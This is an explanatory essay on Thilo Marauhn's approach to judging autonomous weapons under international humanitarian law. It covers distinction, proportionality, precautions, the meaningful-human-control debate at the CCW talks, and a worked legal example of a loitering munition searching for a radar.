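# Thilo Marauhn on applying international humanitarian law to autonomous weapons

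## Thilo Marauhn and the rules on attack that autonomous weapons must meet

Thilo Marauhn, a German scholar of international law and arms control, has argued that lawyers can judge autonomous weapons by the existing rules on attacks in war. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The rules on attacks are part of international humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict. Their main treaty text, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, dates from 1977 and does not mention autonomous weapons. Since 2014 governments have discussed whether the existing rules are enough or whether these weapons need their own treaty, and they have not agreed.

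Marauhn has addressed the subject directly in one presentation and one 12-page book chapter. A longer 2013 paper on armed drones shows more fully how he approaches new military technology.

### Marauhn's work

Marauhn has held a chair in public and international law at the Justus Liebig University Giessen since 2001 and has headed the international law group at the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt since 2016, according to the Asser Institute's *Prof. Dr Thilo Marauhn*. He worked on arms control early on, writing his 1994 doctorate on the legal basis of Germany's rejection of chemical weapons. Justus Liebig University Giessen's *Prof. Dr. Thilo Marauhn* lists him as chairman of Germany's national IHL committee from 2014 and as president, from 2017, of the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, a standing body under Additional Protocol I that can investigate alleged serious violations.

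In September 2021 the University of Amsterdam (2021) announced Marauhn's appointment to a special chair in arms control law, based at the Asser Institute, a research centre for international law in The Hague. The chair mainly covered nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and emerging technologies were one of several topics in its remit. It appears to have ended in 2026. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies announced an event on 24 September that year as the chair's "culmination" but gave no formal end date.

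Marauhn's work relevant to autonomous weapons began with drones. From May 2010 to June 2012 he ran a project at Giessen on how international law could contain unmanned armed systems, funded by the Deutsche Stiftung Friedensforschung (German Foundation for Peace Research). His paper on the findings appeared in the foundation's *Unbemannte bewaffnete Systeme* (2013), when the German government wanted to buy armed drones. He complained that the public debate mixed legal, ethical and strategic arguments, and proposed first establishing which options the law now forbids, then dropping those before weighing the rest. On that basis he found armed drones lawful in principle in a war between states. He found that targeted killings by drone outside any armed conflict were generally unlawful, because human rights law then permits killing only as a last resort to protect life.

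There is less material on autonomous weapons themselves. In May 2014 Marauhn applied the existing law to such weapons in a presentation to a meeting of states in Geneva. He also has a chapter in the book that followed "Dehumanization of Warfare", a conference held in February 2015 by the European University Viadrina in Frankfurt (Oder). *Tagungsbericht über die internationale wissenschaftliche Tagung „Dehumanization of Warfare“* (Singer and Neugebauer, 2015) summarises the conference panel by panel without naming the speakers, so it is not evidence of Marauhn's own views.

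Marauhn's chapter "Meaningful Human Control – and the Politics of International Law" appeared in Heintschel von Heinegg, Frau and Singer's *Dehumanization of Warfare* (2018). In it he doubts that "meaningful human control", a proposed requirement that humans keep real control over individual attacks, works as a legal test. The Frankfurt institute's publication list gives the chapter as Marauhn (2019), *The Notion of Meaningful Human Control in Light of the Law of Armed Conflict*, but the volume and pages (207 to 218) are the same, so both citations refer to one text.

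### The Geneva talks

The 2014 meeting took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols each cover a particular kind of weapon. For example, Protocol III restricts incendiary weapons, and Protocol IV, from 1995, bans lasers designed to blind. States that want a treaty on autonomous weapons have mostly pictured it as another CCW protocol. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda*, the meeting, held from 13 to 16 May, was governments' first on fully autonomous weapons. It was an informal meeting of experts with no power to negotiate.

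In 2019 the parties to the CCW reaffirmed that IHL applies to the development and use of autonomous weapons, but they have not settled whether to add to it. In November 2026 the 128 parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, as Ziegler (2026) reported in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The talks will continue until 2028. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, attributed the lack of a mandate to Russia, which blocked formal negotiations. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also named the United States as an opponent, and reported that the agreed text leaves open whether any future measures will be legally binding.

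### What makes a weapon autonomous

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as guardian of IHL, brought together 21 states and 13 independent experts in March 2014. In its report of the meeting, the ICRC (2014) noted that there was no internationally agreed definition of autonomous weapons. Most proposed definitions nonetheless share a core idea. Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, wrote in 2013 of systems that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention", in a report that the ICRC excerpts in its online casebook.

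The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025, describes how an autonomous weapon works. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors pick up signals such as heat, shape, speed or radar emissions, and the system compares them with a stored "target profile", a generalised description of, for example, a type of military vehicle. A match triggers the strike. The user therefore does not choose the specific object or person that the weapon hits, and does not know exactly when or where it will fire. A weapon can meet this description without artificial intelligence, as a landmine does.

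A more typical modern example is the close-in weapon system on a warship, a gun that detects and shoots at incoming missiles faster than a crew could aim. An operator usually watches and can stop it, but does not pick each target. By contrast, the crew of the Reaper, an American armed drone, watches its video feed at a ground station, chooses the target and fires. Automatic navigation would not make the Reaper autonomous in the relevant sense, and neither would a missile that locks on to a target the crew has already selected. The ICRC also excludes software that only recommends targets to a human.

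According to the ICRC, armed forces currently mostly use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, and nearly always with someone supervising in real time. Mines are the large exception. The ICRC worries that swarms, AI-assisted targeting and loitering munitions (which circle over an area until they find something to strike) are loosening these limits.

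In 2013, Marauhn distinguished drones from autonomous systems on legal grounds. He argued that under IHL a drone is a carrier, like a fighter aircraft, rather than a weapon, and that the harm comes from the munitions on board. He added that the result might differ if unmanned aircraft could one day make their own attack decisions, since the aircraft would then be harder to separate from the weapon. He wrote that this case needed separate examination. His conclusions on drones are therefore weak evidence of his views on autonomous weapons, though they do show his method.

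### The rules on attack

Additional Protocol I sets out the main rules on attacks in international armed conflicts. Article 49(1) defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence", so when a ship's gun shoots at an enemy missile, that is legally an attack.

*Distinction* is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Article 48 sets out the general principle, and Article 51(4) prohibits indiscriminate attacks. These include attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective, and attacks with a weapon that cannot be directed at one or whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite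 military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A warship will nearly always qualify, while a farmhouse may qualify when troops are firing from it and stop qualifying once they leave.

The rule of *proportionality*, in Article 51(5)(b), bans attacks expected to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. It does not forbid all civilian deaths. The rule judges an attack by the harm expected beforehand, so a commander who launches an attack expected to cause plainly excessive harm breaks it even if nobody dies. If the commander reasonably expected little harm, a worse outcome does not by itself make the attack a violation.

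*Precautions in attack*, in Article 57, are duties of conduct. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose means and methods that limit civilian harm, and must not launch an attack they expect to be disproportionate. They must warn civilians when circumstances permit. If it becomes clear that the target is not a military objective, or that the harm would be excessive, the attacker must cancel or suspend the attack. In his drone paper, Marauhn similarly argued, drawing on experience with cruise missiles, that operators need a way to break off an attack when a target changes late or the equipment fails, even if that means losing the drone.

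*Weapons review* comes much earlier. Under Article 36, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Marauhn accepted that a drone is a means of warfare, but leaned against calling it new in the relevant sense, because its main novelty was the distance between the operator and the aircraft, and guided missiles had long worked at a distance. An earlier expert opinion for the German parliament's technology assessment office, to which he contributed, took the view that Article 36 did apply. The argument about distance would not seem to help a state that acquires an autonomous weapon, where the novelty lies in who or what selects the target. This is an inference, since Marauhn did not take up the point in 2013.

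The *Martens Clause*, in Article 1(2), provides that where no specific rule applies, people remain under the protection of custom, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. Lawyers disagree about how much the clause can forbid on its own.

The Protocol binds only the states that have joined it, and the United States, Israel and India have not. Customary international law, which arises from general practice that states accept as law, binds them anyway. The rule numbers below come from the ICRC's study of customary IHL.

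| Rule | Additional Protocol I | Does it bind states outside the Protocol? |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Articles 48 and 51(4) | Yes, as custom (Rules 1, 7 and 11–13) |
| Proportionality | Article 51(5)(b) | Yes, as custom (Rule 14) |
| Precautions in attack | Article 57 | Yes, as custom (Rules 15–21) |
| Weapons review | Article 36 | Disputed |
| Martens Clause | Article 1(2) | Yes, as custom; the 1949 Geneva Conventions also contain a version |

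Governments contest some details of the ICRC study, but hardly any would deny that distinction and proportionality bind everyone. The law on weapons review is less settled. The study has no rule on it, and the United States reviews its new weapons under its own regulations. The ICRC derives a similar duty from the obligation of parties to a conflict to ensure respect for IHL, which requires them to find out whether their weapons can comply with it. Additional Protocol I does not cover civil wars, but Marauhn concluded in 2013 that largely the same rules on attack apply in them, with the added difficulty of telling fighters from civilians.

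### Unlawful weapons and unlawful attacks

Lawyers separate weapons law, which concerns the weapon itself, from targeting law, which concerns a particular attack. A rifle is a lawful weapon, but a soldier who shoots a prisoner with it commits a crime. A chemical shell is unlawful even if the soldier fires it at a tank in an empty desert.

Some weapons are unlawful because a treaty or custom bans the type, as with chemical and biological weapons. Others are unlawful because, by nature, they cause superfluous injury or are indiscriminate. Apart from the treaties on mines, no treaty bans a type of weapon because it is autonomous. The argument that an autonomous weapon is unlawful in itself therefore usually depends on whether it is indiscriminate by nature. The ICRC's standard is that a weapon must be capable of lawful use in all normal or expected circumstances. A more permissive standard requires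 only that a commander could use the weapon lawfully in some realistic setting, such as the open sea. Many more autonomous weapons would meet the second standard.

Even on its stricter standard, the ICRC regards only some autonomous weapons as unlawful, namely those whose users cannot understand, predict or explain what the system will do. It compares using them to firing blind. It puts in this group weapons whose machine learning can change how they work after activation, and probably complex swarms. The weak point in this argument is the step from opacity to illegality. Users might know from long testing how reliably a system finds the right targets without being able to explain how it does so, and the customary rule concerns directing the weapon and limiting its effects. The ICRC answers that with such systems a commander has only probabilities tied to anticipated conditions, and cannot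 reasonably foresee the effects of a given attack. That seems persuasive for a system that keeps learning in the field, but less so for one with fixed software in simple surroundings.

A weapon that passes this test can still be used unlawfully. Suppose a navy sets the same defensive gun to automatic mode twice, once in mid-ocean during a missile attack and once in a strait under a busy civilian air route. Even if the navy's lawyers were right to approve the gun, the officer who switches it on in the strait could be launching an indiscriminate attack or failing to take feasible precautions.

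Marauhn treated armed drones as a matter of this second kind. He found almost no treaty or customary rules on developing, producing, acquiring or possessing them, and concluded that their legality depends on how armed forces use them. His later work on autonomous weapons also relies on existing law and the context of the attack, so it depends mostly on the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions, and on the people who have to apply them.

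## Marauhn on meaningful human control as a legal test

Meaningful human control, the subject of Marauhn's 2018 chapter, has been the best-known alternative in Geneva to his reliance on existing law. The phrase's popularity with many governments does not make it usable as a legal test.

### Where the phrase came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons and takes its name from the Protocol's article on weapons review. Article 36 published *Killer Robots* (2013) in response to an inconsistency in British policy. Ministers had told Parliament that weapons would always operate under human control. In a 2011 doctrine note, however, the Ministry of Defence described letting an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors as a small technical step, and as entirely legal if the system applied the rules properly.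 The two statements are compatible if "human control" is read loosely, because a person always sets the parameters of a mission. Article 36 added the word "meaningful" to rule out that reading.

The paper listed three minimum requirements for meaningful human control. The operator and the planners need *information* about the target area, the reason the system has suggested a particular object, the aims of the mission and the weapon's likely effects. A person must start the attack by a positive *action*. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be *accountable* for the outcome. These requirements apply to each attack. One attack may cover several objects, but control stops being meaningful once a system carries out a series of attacks that each need fresh thought.

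The organisation wanted a treaty, and it conceded that existing law neither explicitly bans fully autonomous weapons nor explicitly requires this kind of control. In a memorandum for delegates to the 2014 meeting, Article 36 (2014) argued that existing law already implies human control over when, where and how armed forces use weapons, and that states should now make the requirement explicit. This matters legally because if the requirement is already implicit, a treaty would only spell it out, and even states that refused to sign would have to respect it. Otherwise, the requirement would not bind those states.

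The memorandum also explained why a person "in the loop" is not enough. Someone who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on, and knows nothing else, controls very little. Control depends on whether the user can predict the weapon's effects, and users of existing weapons do this partly by limiting where and for how long the weapon acts alone. For example, a commander fires a sensor-fused weapon over a chosen area, where it searches for something like the heat of a tank's engine and strikes the first match. A tractor or a school bus might also match, so the commander needs to know what is in the area, which is easier if the area is small and the search short.

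Many states welcomed the idea at the May 2014 meeting. Wareham (2014), in *Report on Activities*, called human control over targeting and attack decisions the main point of common ground, and listed Austria, France, Germany, Mexico and the United Kingdom among its supporters. Wareham coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which was promoting the concept. According to Article 36's *Autonomous weapons, meaningful human control and the CCW*, the chair reported more cautiously that many speakers thought the concept could be useful, while others wanted further study.

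The phrase appealed to diplomats for practical reasons. Most delegations thought it too early to define autonomous weapons, and they could start discussing control without a definition. Control also concerned every state, whereas only a few could expect to build the most advanced systems. Daniele Amoroso, an international lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher, add that the phrase can be understood without technical knowledge and is ambiguous enough to bridge opposing positions.

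That ambiguity was already causing problems in 2014. The United States spoke of "appropriate" levels of human judgment, and Wareham counted it and India as the only states that seemed hesitant about the concept. Germany supported human control but said the concept might not be a legal principle, though it could guide the discussion. The Netherlands asked how international law could recognise it. Waxman, one of the invited legal experts, warned that the concept could cast doubt on many systems already in service. Crootof later noted in *A Meaningful Floor for Meaningful Human Control* (2016) that support had grown so wide that some people considered the principle customary law, although there was no consensus on its meaning. The claim about custom looks weak because custom requires states to accept a practice as law, and it is hard to say what they have accepted when they disagree about what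 it demands.

### The argument of the chapter

The table of contents of *Dehumanization of Warfare* (2018) lists an introduction and five other sections for Marauhn's chapter. The headings show the order of the argument and some of its emphasis, but not Marauhn's reasons.

"The Politics of Terminology" comes first and, at about four pages, is the longest section. Marauhn evidently regarded the choice of term as political, and the Geneva debate suggests why someone might. Article 36 listed "significant", "appropriate", "proper" and "necessary" as words for the same or similar concepts, but some are more demanding than others. A government that promises "appropriate" human judgment can argue that very little is appropriate for a fast defensive gun. Article 36 also had an open political purpose. In 2013 it wanted the definition of meaningful human control to be the central focus of efforts to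 prohibit fully autonomous weapons, so whoever settled the definition would also largely decide what the ban covered. It is not clear from the heading whether Marauhn made these points.

The section "Cognition (Predictability) and Volition (Intent) as Elements of Human Control", on page 214, follows one on time and place in targeting. Cognition concerns whether the user can predict what the weapon will do, and volition concerns whether the user intends it. Criminal law also uses this pair, as serious crimes commonly require both knowledge and will.

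An example, which is not Marauhn's, shows that a commander's ability to predict a result and intention to cause it do not always go together. A commander sends a loitering munition to destroy an enemy air-defence radar. If tests show that it homes in only on that type of radar, the commander can predict the strike and intends it. If the munition sometimes confuses military radars with those of civilian airports and the commander does not know this, the intention is the same but the prediction is unreliable. If the commander knows of the fault and launches near an airport anyway, the prediction is sound again, but it is hard to say whether accepting a risk counts as intending the result.

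The next heading is "Value-Based and Discretionary Decision-Making?", and the last is "Meeting the Challenges of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems by Contextual Application of the Law". The last section and the list of references both begin on page 217, and the chapter ends on page 218. That leaves only about a page for Marauhn's proposal, which is enough for a conclusion but hardly for a method that a commander or a reviewing lawyer could follow.

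"Contextual application" most naturally means that lawyers should apply the existing rules to the circumstances of each attack, instead of adding a general standard of control. That reading would fit Marauhn's treatment of drones in 2013 and his 2014 presentation, in which, Wareham reports, he called the launch of the attack the decisive point for establishing responsibility. A post on the ICRC's blog, *Autonomous control is human control* (2018), sets out a similar approach more fully. Under that approach, attackers can in some circumstances meet their duty to take precautions by relying on an autonomous weapon, but in others they may need a great deal of direct human involvement.

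The headings of Marauhn's chapter contain no verdict on meaningful human control. The closest thing to one is in Singer and Neugebauer's summary of the 2015 conference from which the book grew. In reporting on the final panel, they write that the concept is unsuited as a standard in debates on IHL, and that existing law has sufficient norms even for situations in which events are separated in time and place. The summary names no speakers, but this passage is probably a report of Marauhn's talk. It matches the topic of his chapter and its heading on time and place, and elsewhere the summary uses the English phrase "value-based decision making", which is close to another of his headings.

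The same panel summary also describes predictability as central to applying law made for humans, and suggests banning autonomous systems so unpredictable that nobody can guarantee they will act lawfully. The proposed ban may well have been someone else's, even though Marauhn has a heading on predictability, because the panel covered several subjects and the summary introduces its verdict on meaningful human control with "hingegen" ("by contrast").

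Singer and Neugebauer give the verdict on meaningful human control without an argument. Vagueness alone is not a very strong argument against the concept, because military lawyers already apply vague terms such as "excessive" harm and "feasible" precautions. A better argument is that, unlike those terms, meaningful human control is not in a treaty and does not have decades of practice behind it. Its supporters disagree even about when a person must exercise it.

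### A version with testable content

Amoroso and Tamburrini have tried to remedy the vagueness by identifying three purposes of human control. A person must act as a fail-safe, catching errors before they harm civilians. A person must be in a position to bear criminal responsibility if the attack is a war crime. And a person, not a machine, must make decisions about the life, physical integrity and property of people in war.

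Their argument for the first role is that machines make different kinds of mistakes from soldiers, whether or not they perform worse on average. In tests designed to fool them, image-recognition systems have mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. A weapon with a better overall record than soldiers could still make a disastrous error that any attentive person would have noticed.

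They then propose "if-then" rules that set the required level of control according to what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. They adapt the levels from a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

| Level | Division of work | When Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| 2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses | By default |
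| 3 | A program selects and a person must approve | Targets fixed at the planning stage, or places without civilians, such as the high seas |
| 4 | A program selects and attacks while a person can abort | Purely defensive systems used against objects, such as incoming missiles |
| 5 | A program selects and attacks with no further human involvement | Never, unless limits on area and time are so tight that the decision is still traceable to a person |

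States would have to agree internationally on any exception to the first two levels. Features that make a weapon less predictable, such as loitering, swarming or learned decision-making, would count in favour of more control.

This answers the complaint that nobody could apply the concept, because a reviewing lawyer could ask which level a weapon uses and whether an agreed exception covers it. A salvo of guided missiles fired at a particular line of tanks falls under level 1, even if the missiles divide the tanks among themselves, because a person has chosen that line. A missile that searches a designated area for anything resembling a tank fits level 1 less easily.

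Amoroso and Tamburrini's model is less complete as a reply to Marauhn. They offer it as a basis for national weapons reviews and for a possible new CCW protocol. The model shows that states could write a workable rule, but not that current law contains one. They also reject any single formula for all weapons, so their version of control is contextual. If the natural reading of Marauhn's proposal is right, their real disagreement with it is over the starting point. Their model forbids a low level of control until states agree to allow it, while existing law lets a commander use a lawful weapon with little supervision if the attack complies with the rules.

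### Control when the machine follows the rules

Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) argue in *Programmed to Obey* that human control would still be important even if autonomous weapons could follow IHL as well as soldiers do, or better.

Their reason is that IHL permits soldiers to attack enemy combatants but does not oblige them to. George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, did not shoot at an enemy who ran along a trench half-dressed, holding up his trousers, although shooting would have been lawful. Shany and Shereshevsky fear that a machine programmed to apply the rules perfectly would systematically use force to the full extent the law allows. Better compliance might then mean less mercy for combatants. Soldiers also act out of anger and cruelty, so Shany and Shereshevsky do not rest their argument on compassion alone. They want to preserve the possibility that a person decides not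 to fire, for whatever reason.

Marauhn calls meaningful human control a vague term and adopts a narrow definition, under which an operator must be able to intervene in the targeting decision at some point during the engagement. Designing the weapon or deciding to deploy it does not count. Marauhn finds some support for such a requirement in the general principles of IHL and more in human rights law. He suggests that human rights law could take precedence over IHL on a concern that the drafters of IHL did not anticipate.

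Marauhn's approach does not readily resolve this, because applying distinction, proportionality and precautions more carefully does not help if the machine already satisfies them. But an artillery crew firing at troops over a hill cannot see who is holding up his trousers either, and the law has never treated artillery as unlawful for that reason. A soldier's freedom to hold fire also does not by itself oblige the state to preserve that freedom in every weapon. Shany and Shereshevsky give states a serious reason to adopt a new rule, but their case that the rule already exists is weaker, particularly within IHL. An approach confined to the law of armed conflict would leave out the human rights part of that case.

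### Cognition and volition as a control requirement

In a heading, Marauhn calls cognition and volition "elements of human control", so he does not appear to have rejected control itself. These elements overlap heavily with what Article 36 asked for. Its demand for information corresponds roughly to cognition, and its demand for a positive action to volition. The 2014 memorandum also says that, under IHL, those who plan an attack should be able to predict how the weapon will operate. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* likewise lists predictability as one of five parts of the concept, and treats understanding the weapon and its surroundings as ways to increase predictability.

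Replacing "meaningful" with "predictable" does not remove the vagueness either. Wareham records that France asked at the 2014 meeting what "predictable" means and how predictable autonomous weapons are. A commander may know that a weapon picks the right target 99 times in 100 without knowing which strike will be the wrong one, and someone still has to decide whether that is predictable enough. Predictability has the advantage that engineers can test for it, at least in conditions that resemble the battlefield.

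Cognition and volition therefore amount to a control requirement, but probably a weaker one than the campaigners wanted, because a user can satisfy both at launch. Suppose a commander releases a well-tested weapon for twelve hours over a desert where only enemy troops are present, and cannot recall it. The commander can predict what it will do and intends it to do that. For Shany and Shereshevsky this is not meaningful control, because nobody can intervene during the engagement. Amoroso and Tamburrini would require a person to approve each target even in the desert. Under the existing rules the attack could be lawful, provided the commander has good reason to expect the desert to stay free of civilians for all twelve hours.

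## Applying distinction, proportionality and precautions when a weapon selects its target

The desert attack is an easy case because little changes there after launch. Elsewhere, civilians move and targets change, so it matters when lawyers judge the attack. Marauhn addressed this in Geneva on 15 May 2014, in a talk that the *Provisional Agenda* (2014) lists as "Responsibility and accountability".

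Wareham summarises the talk in three sentences, without giving Marauhn's reasons. Marauhn described responsibility as primarily a matter of command and control, not technology. He said that the decisive moment for establishing it is "the launching of the attack", and that the programmer, the commander or the civilian supervisor would not escape IHL or criminal law. A reply at the same session by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a co-founder of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, confirms the point about launch.

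### Launch as the decisive moment

The wording of Additional Protocol I supports Marauhn's choice of moment. Article 57 forbids deciding to "launch" a disproportionate attack. Article 85 makes it a grave breach, which is a war crime, to launch an indiscriminate attack knowing that it will cause excessive harm to civilians or civilian objects. Wareham does not report whether Marauhn relied on these articles.

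A soldier with a rifle chooses the target and fires at almost the same time. An autonomous weapon separates these steps, and lawyers disagree about whether the "attack" begins when a person activates the weapon or only when the sensors find a match. In the March 2026 edition of its position paper, the ICRC treats each selection and engagement of a target as a separate attack, but says they all begin at activation. Its main reason is that people must assess whether an attack is lawful, and after activation no person takes part in selecting the target. It also points to the CCW's amended protocol on mines, under which several rules that usually govern attacks apply from the moment someone lays the mine.

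The ICRC therefore agrees with Marauhn about the timing, but spells out that the commander must at that moment judge every strike the weapon could make, whatever might trigger it, across the whole area and time it is active. That includes changes the commander could reasonably foresee. Nash (2014), the director of Article 36, took a similar line in *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems, 15 May 2014*, saying that IHL requires commanders to judge the legality of individual attacks case by case. A single judgment at launch can meet that requirement only if the possible strikes are few and similar, which is why the ICRC wants tight limits on targets, area and duration.

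### Distinction across time and place

Marauhn's chapter in *Dehumanization of Warfare* includes a section titled "Time and Place as Challenges of Targeting". Distinction is difficult because the commander has to know at launch what the weapon will encounter later and elsewhere.

These rules are harder to apply when a target may not keep its legal status for long. Tanks, military radars and warships are military objectives by nature, and they generally remain so for as long as a weapon is likely to search for them. Requisitioned trucks are military objectives only while the enemy is using them. According to the ICRC, such objects are also harder to distinguish from civilian objects. A weapon that responds to the sonar signature of a type of submarine is unlikely to attack a merchant ship, but one that looks for utility trucks could easily hit a family fleeing in the same model.

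The commander therefore needs to know whether anything other than enemy vehicles could trigger a strike. In the ICRC's view, activating the weapon without knowing this is in itself an indiscriminate attack. The commander also has to understand how darkness, weather and enemy deception affect the sensors.

Lawful targeting is even harder when the targets are people, because a soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight becomes protected within seconds. A soldier putting down a rifle and one about to shoulder it may look much the same to a sensor. Even states disagree about what a white flag means, with some reading it as surrender and others only as a wish to negotiate. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which using autonomous weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of violations. In the desert attack, an absence of civilians is therefore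 not enough if the weapon targets soldiers rather than vehicles, because some of the soldiers may be wounded or trying to surrender by the twelfth hour.

### Proportionality and value-based decisions

Marauhn phrases his heading on value-based and discretionary decision-making as a question, and the two adjectives raise separate problems. Proportionality requires a value judgment because civilian lives and military advantage have no common unit. Commanders also have discretion, since they may decline a lawful attack or choose between several lawful ones.

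Experts at the 2014 meeting disagreed about whether a machine could do this. According to Wareham, Sharkey argued that there is no quantitative way to balance military advantage against civilian lives, and that applying the rule requires an experienced commander's judgment. Waxman challenged the idea that compliance with IHL inherently requires human judgment.

Some of this disagreement goes away if a person makes the value judgment in advance. A machine may well be able to count the people near a target. It does not have to work out how many deaths would be excessive if the commander has already set a limit, for example by ruling out any strike when a person is within 200 metres of the target. Israel similarly suggested at the meeting that a weapon could be programmed to hold back and wait for human input when the situation is unclear.

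A fixed limit works less well when the value of the target changes. The ICRC points out that destroying identical objects can bring different advantages as the wider military situation develops. A limit that was right at launch may therefore be too permissive two hours later. Proportionality also covers foreseeable indirect harm, such as the effects on a hospital after a strike cuts its power, which a count of people near the target would miss.

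Proportionality also depends on what the commander counts as the military advantage. Several states, including Germany, France and the United Kingdom, say the commander must consider the advantage of the attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this for loitering weapons sent against radars as part of a coordinated assault on an air-defence system, so the commander may value each strike by what it contributes to that assault. But the assault must be a finite event with defined limits. Otherwise, a commander could weigh victory in the whole campaign against the harm to each group of civilians the weapon came across. If the strikes are not part of such an assault, the commander must justify each one separately.

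So an autonomous weapon can comply with proportionality without making value-based decisions, if a person has made them and those decisions still fit the facts when the weapon fires. The discretion to hold fire is harder to preserve, because a commander can use it for the operation as a whole but not for a particular soldier whom nobody has yet seen.

### Precautions and the duty to cancel

Jeffrey Thurnher's chapter on feasible precautions in *Dehumanization of Warfare* goes through the duties of precaution one by one, including the duty to choose, among objectives that offer a similar military advantage, the one least dangerous to civilians. An attacker can do much of what these duties require before launch, but the reason to cancel an attack often appears only afterwards.

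Marauhn emphasized launch when speaking about responsibility, but he may have thought this duty continued afterwards. In 2013 he had argued that drone operators need a way to break off an attack. He would presumably have wanted the same for autonomous weapons, though Wareham's summary does not mention it.

Article 57 requires an attacker to cancel an attack if it "becomes apparent" that it would be unlawful. The ICRC rejects a narrow reading under which commanders would escape this duty if their weapon had no data link, because they could neither learn of the problem nor stop the attack. In its view, using an autonomous weapon does not excuse the attacker from precautions that would have been feasible with another weapon. If a munition that an operator can call off was available and would have reduced the danger to civilians, the commander may have been obliged to use it. The ICRC also says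 that neither instructions issued before the attack nor a self-deactivation mechanism is sufficient on its own.

This is persuasive, but it depends on what was available. At the 2014 meeting, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security named speed and lost communications as the two main reasons for taking people out of the loop. If the enemy is jamming every radio link, operators may not have any munition they can recall. The United States argued at the same meeting that a weapon able to deactivate itself at the last moment might then prevent harm that a person without a connection could not. It seems right to count this ability towards feasible precautions, even if it cannot replace them. If no weapon offers adequate safeguards, the commander can still wait or not attack at all.

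### A worked example: searching for a radar

In an example invented for this report, a commander launches a loitering munition at 10:00 to search 10 square kilometres of farmland for a mobile air-defence radar. The munition will search for 60 minutes and has no data link. It homes in only on the emissions of that type of radar, and nothing civilian in the area transmits a similar signal. The radar threatens aircraft due to cross the area before 11:00. Several days of surveillance have shown that the only road is empty until about 13:00, when villagers come home from market. The warhead is dangerous to people within about 50 metres.

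At launch, the attack appears to comply with all three rules. The radar is a military objective by nature, and a tractor cannot trigger a strike. The commander expects little or no civilian harm and a considerable advantage. The surveillance, the narrow target profile and the short search are serious precautions. The main doubt is about the choice of munition. If the unit had one with a data link that would have worked equally well, the commander should probably have used it.

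After 35 minutes, families fleeing an unexpected fire in a nearby village enter the area. Proportionality depends on the harm the commander expected, so their arrival does not make the launch unlawful in hindsight. It also does not necessarily make a strike excessive, since a circle with a radius of 50 metres covers about 7,900 square metres, less than a thousandth of the search area. This comparison somewhat understates the risk, however, because mobile radars and fleeing families both tend to use roads.

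With a data link, an operator who saw the families would have to reconsider the strike and call it off if it now looked excessive. Without one, the munition keeps searching for another 25 minutes. If it then finds the radar beside the families and kills some of them, the attack may still have been lawful, provided their arrival was not reasonably foreseeable and the commander had no feasible safer option.

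Now suppose the commander sets the same munition to search for six hours, until 16:00. The attack still meets the requirement of distinction, since the radar remains a military objective and the munition ignores everything else, but the proportionality judgment no longer holds. Three of the six hours fall after the villagers return, so the commander can no longer expect an empty road. By then the aircraft will also have been gone for hours, so destroying the radar would still have some value, but less than the commander had in mind at 10:00. A strike at 15:00 might be proportionate if the radar stood alone in a field, but the commander cannot know at launch where it will be.

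The longer attack also fails the requirement to take precautions. Surveillance that justified a one-hour search does not justify a six-hour one, particularly when it shows that people will be on the road. The commander could end the search before 13:00, exclude a strip along the road or use a munition that an operator can watch and stop. Even a six-hour search could be lawful with such a munition. The longer attack goes wrong because the commander relies on a single judgment after the facts behind it have changed.

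### The objection that launch is not the final decision

David Akerson, who delivered ICRAC's (2014) reply to Marauhn, agreed with focusing on the release of the weapon, but said that with an autonomous weapon the machine makes the final decision, after the last human one. In ICRAC's view, human programming does not change this, because the program is part of the system, which therefore operates under its own control. ICRAC also argued that people cannot anticipate the conditions the system will meet or predict its behaviour, even if nothing malfunctions. Akerson ended by asking whether this does not imply a "progressive release of control and responsibility" from humans to machines.

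Acheson (2014), in *Meaningful deliberation*, contrasts this with the argument by Waxman and the United States that people remain involved because a commander assesses the operational context and decides to deploy the weapon. Both descriptions fit the radar example. The commander decides to attack a certain type of radar within a certain area and period, and the munition then selects which radar to hit and when, without further human input.

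ICRAC's claim that people cannot anticipate the conditions is too strong for the one-hour search, because the commander has good information about the area and the munition responds to a single kind of signal. The claim is much closer to the truth for a six-hour search, and would be closer still for a weapon that looked for trucks in a town. How much control passes to the machine therefore depends largely on time, area and the type of target.

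Responsibility does not pass to the machine in the same way. A commander who launches the six-hour search gives up more control, and does wrong at 10:00 by giving it up. The objection is stronger when the weapon does something nobody could have foreseen, even though everyone tested it properly and used it with care. Marauhn's decisive moment still exists in that case, but there may be no fault in it.

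### Responsibility of states and individuals

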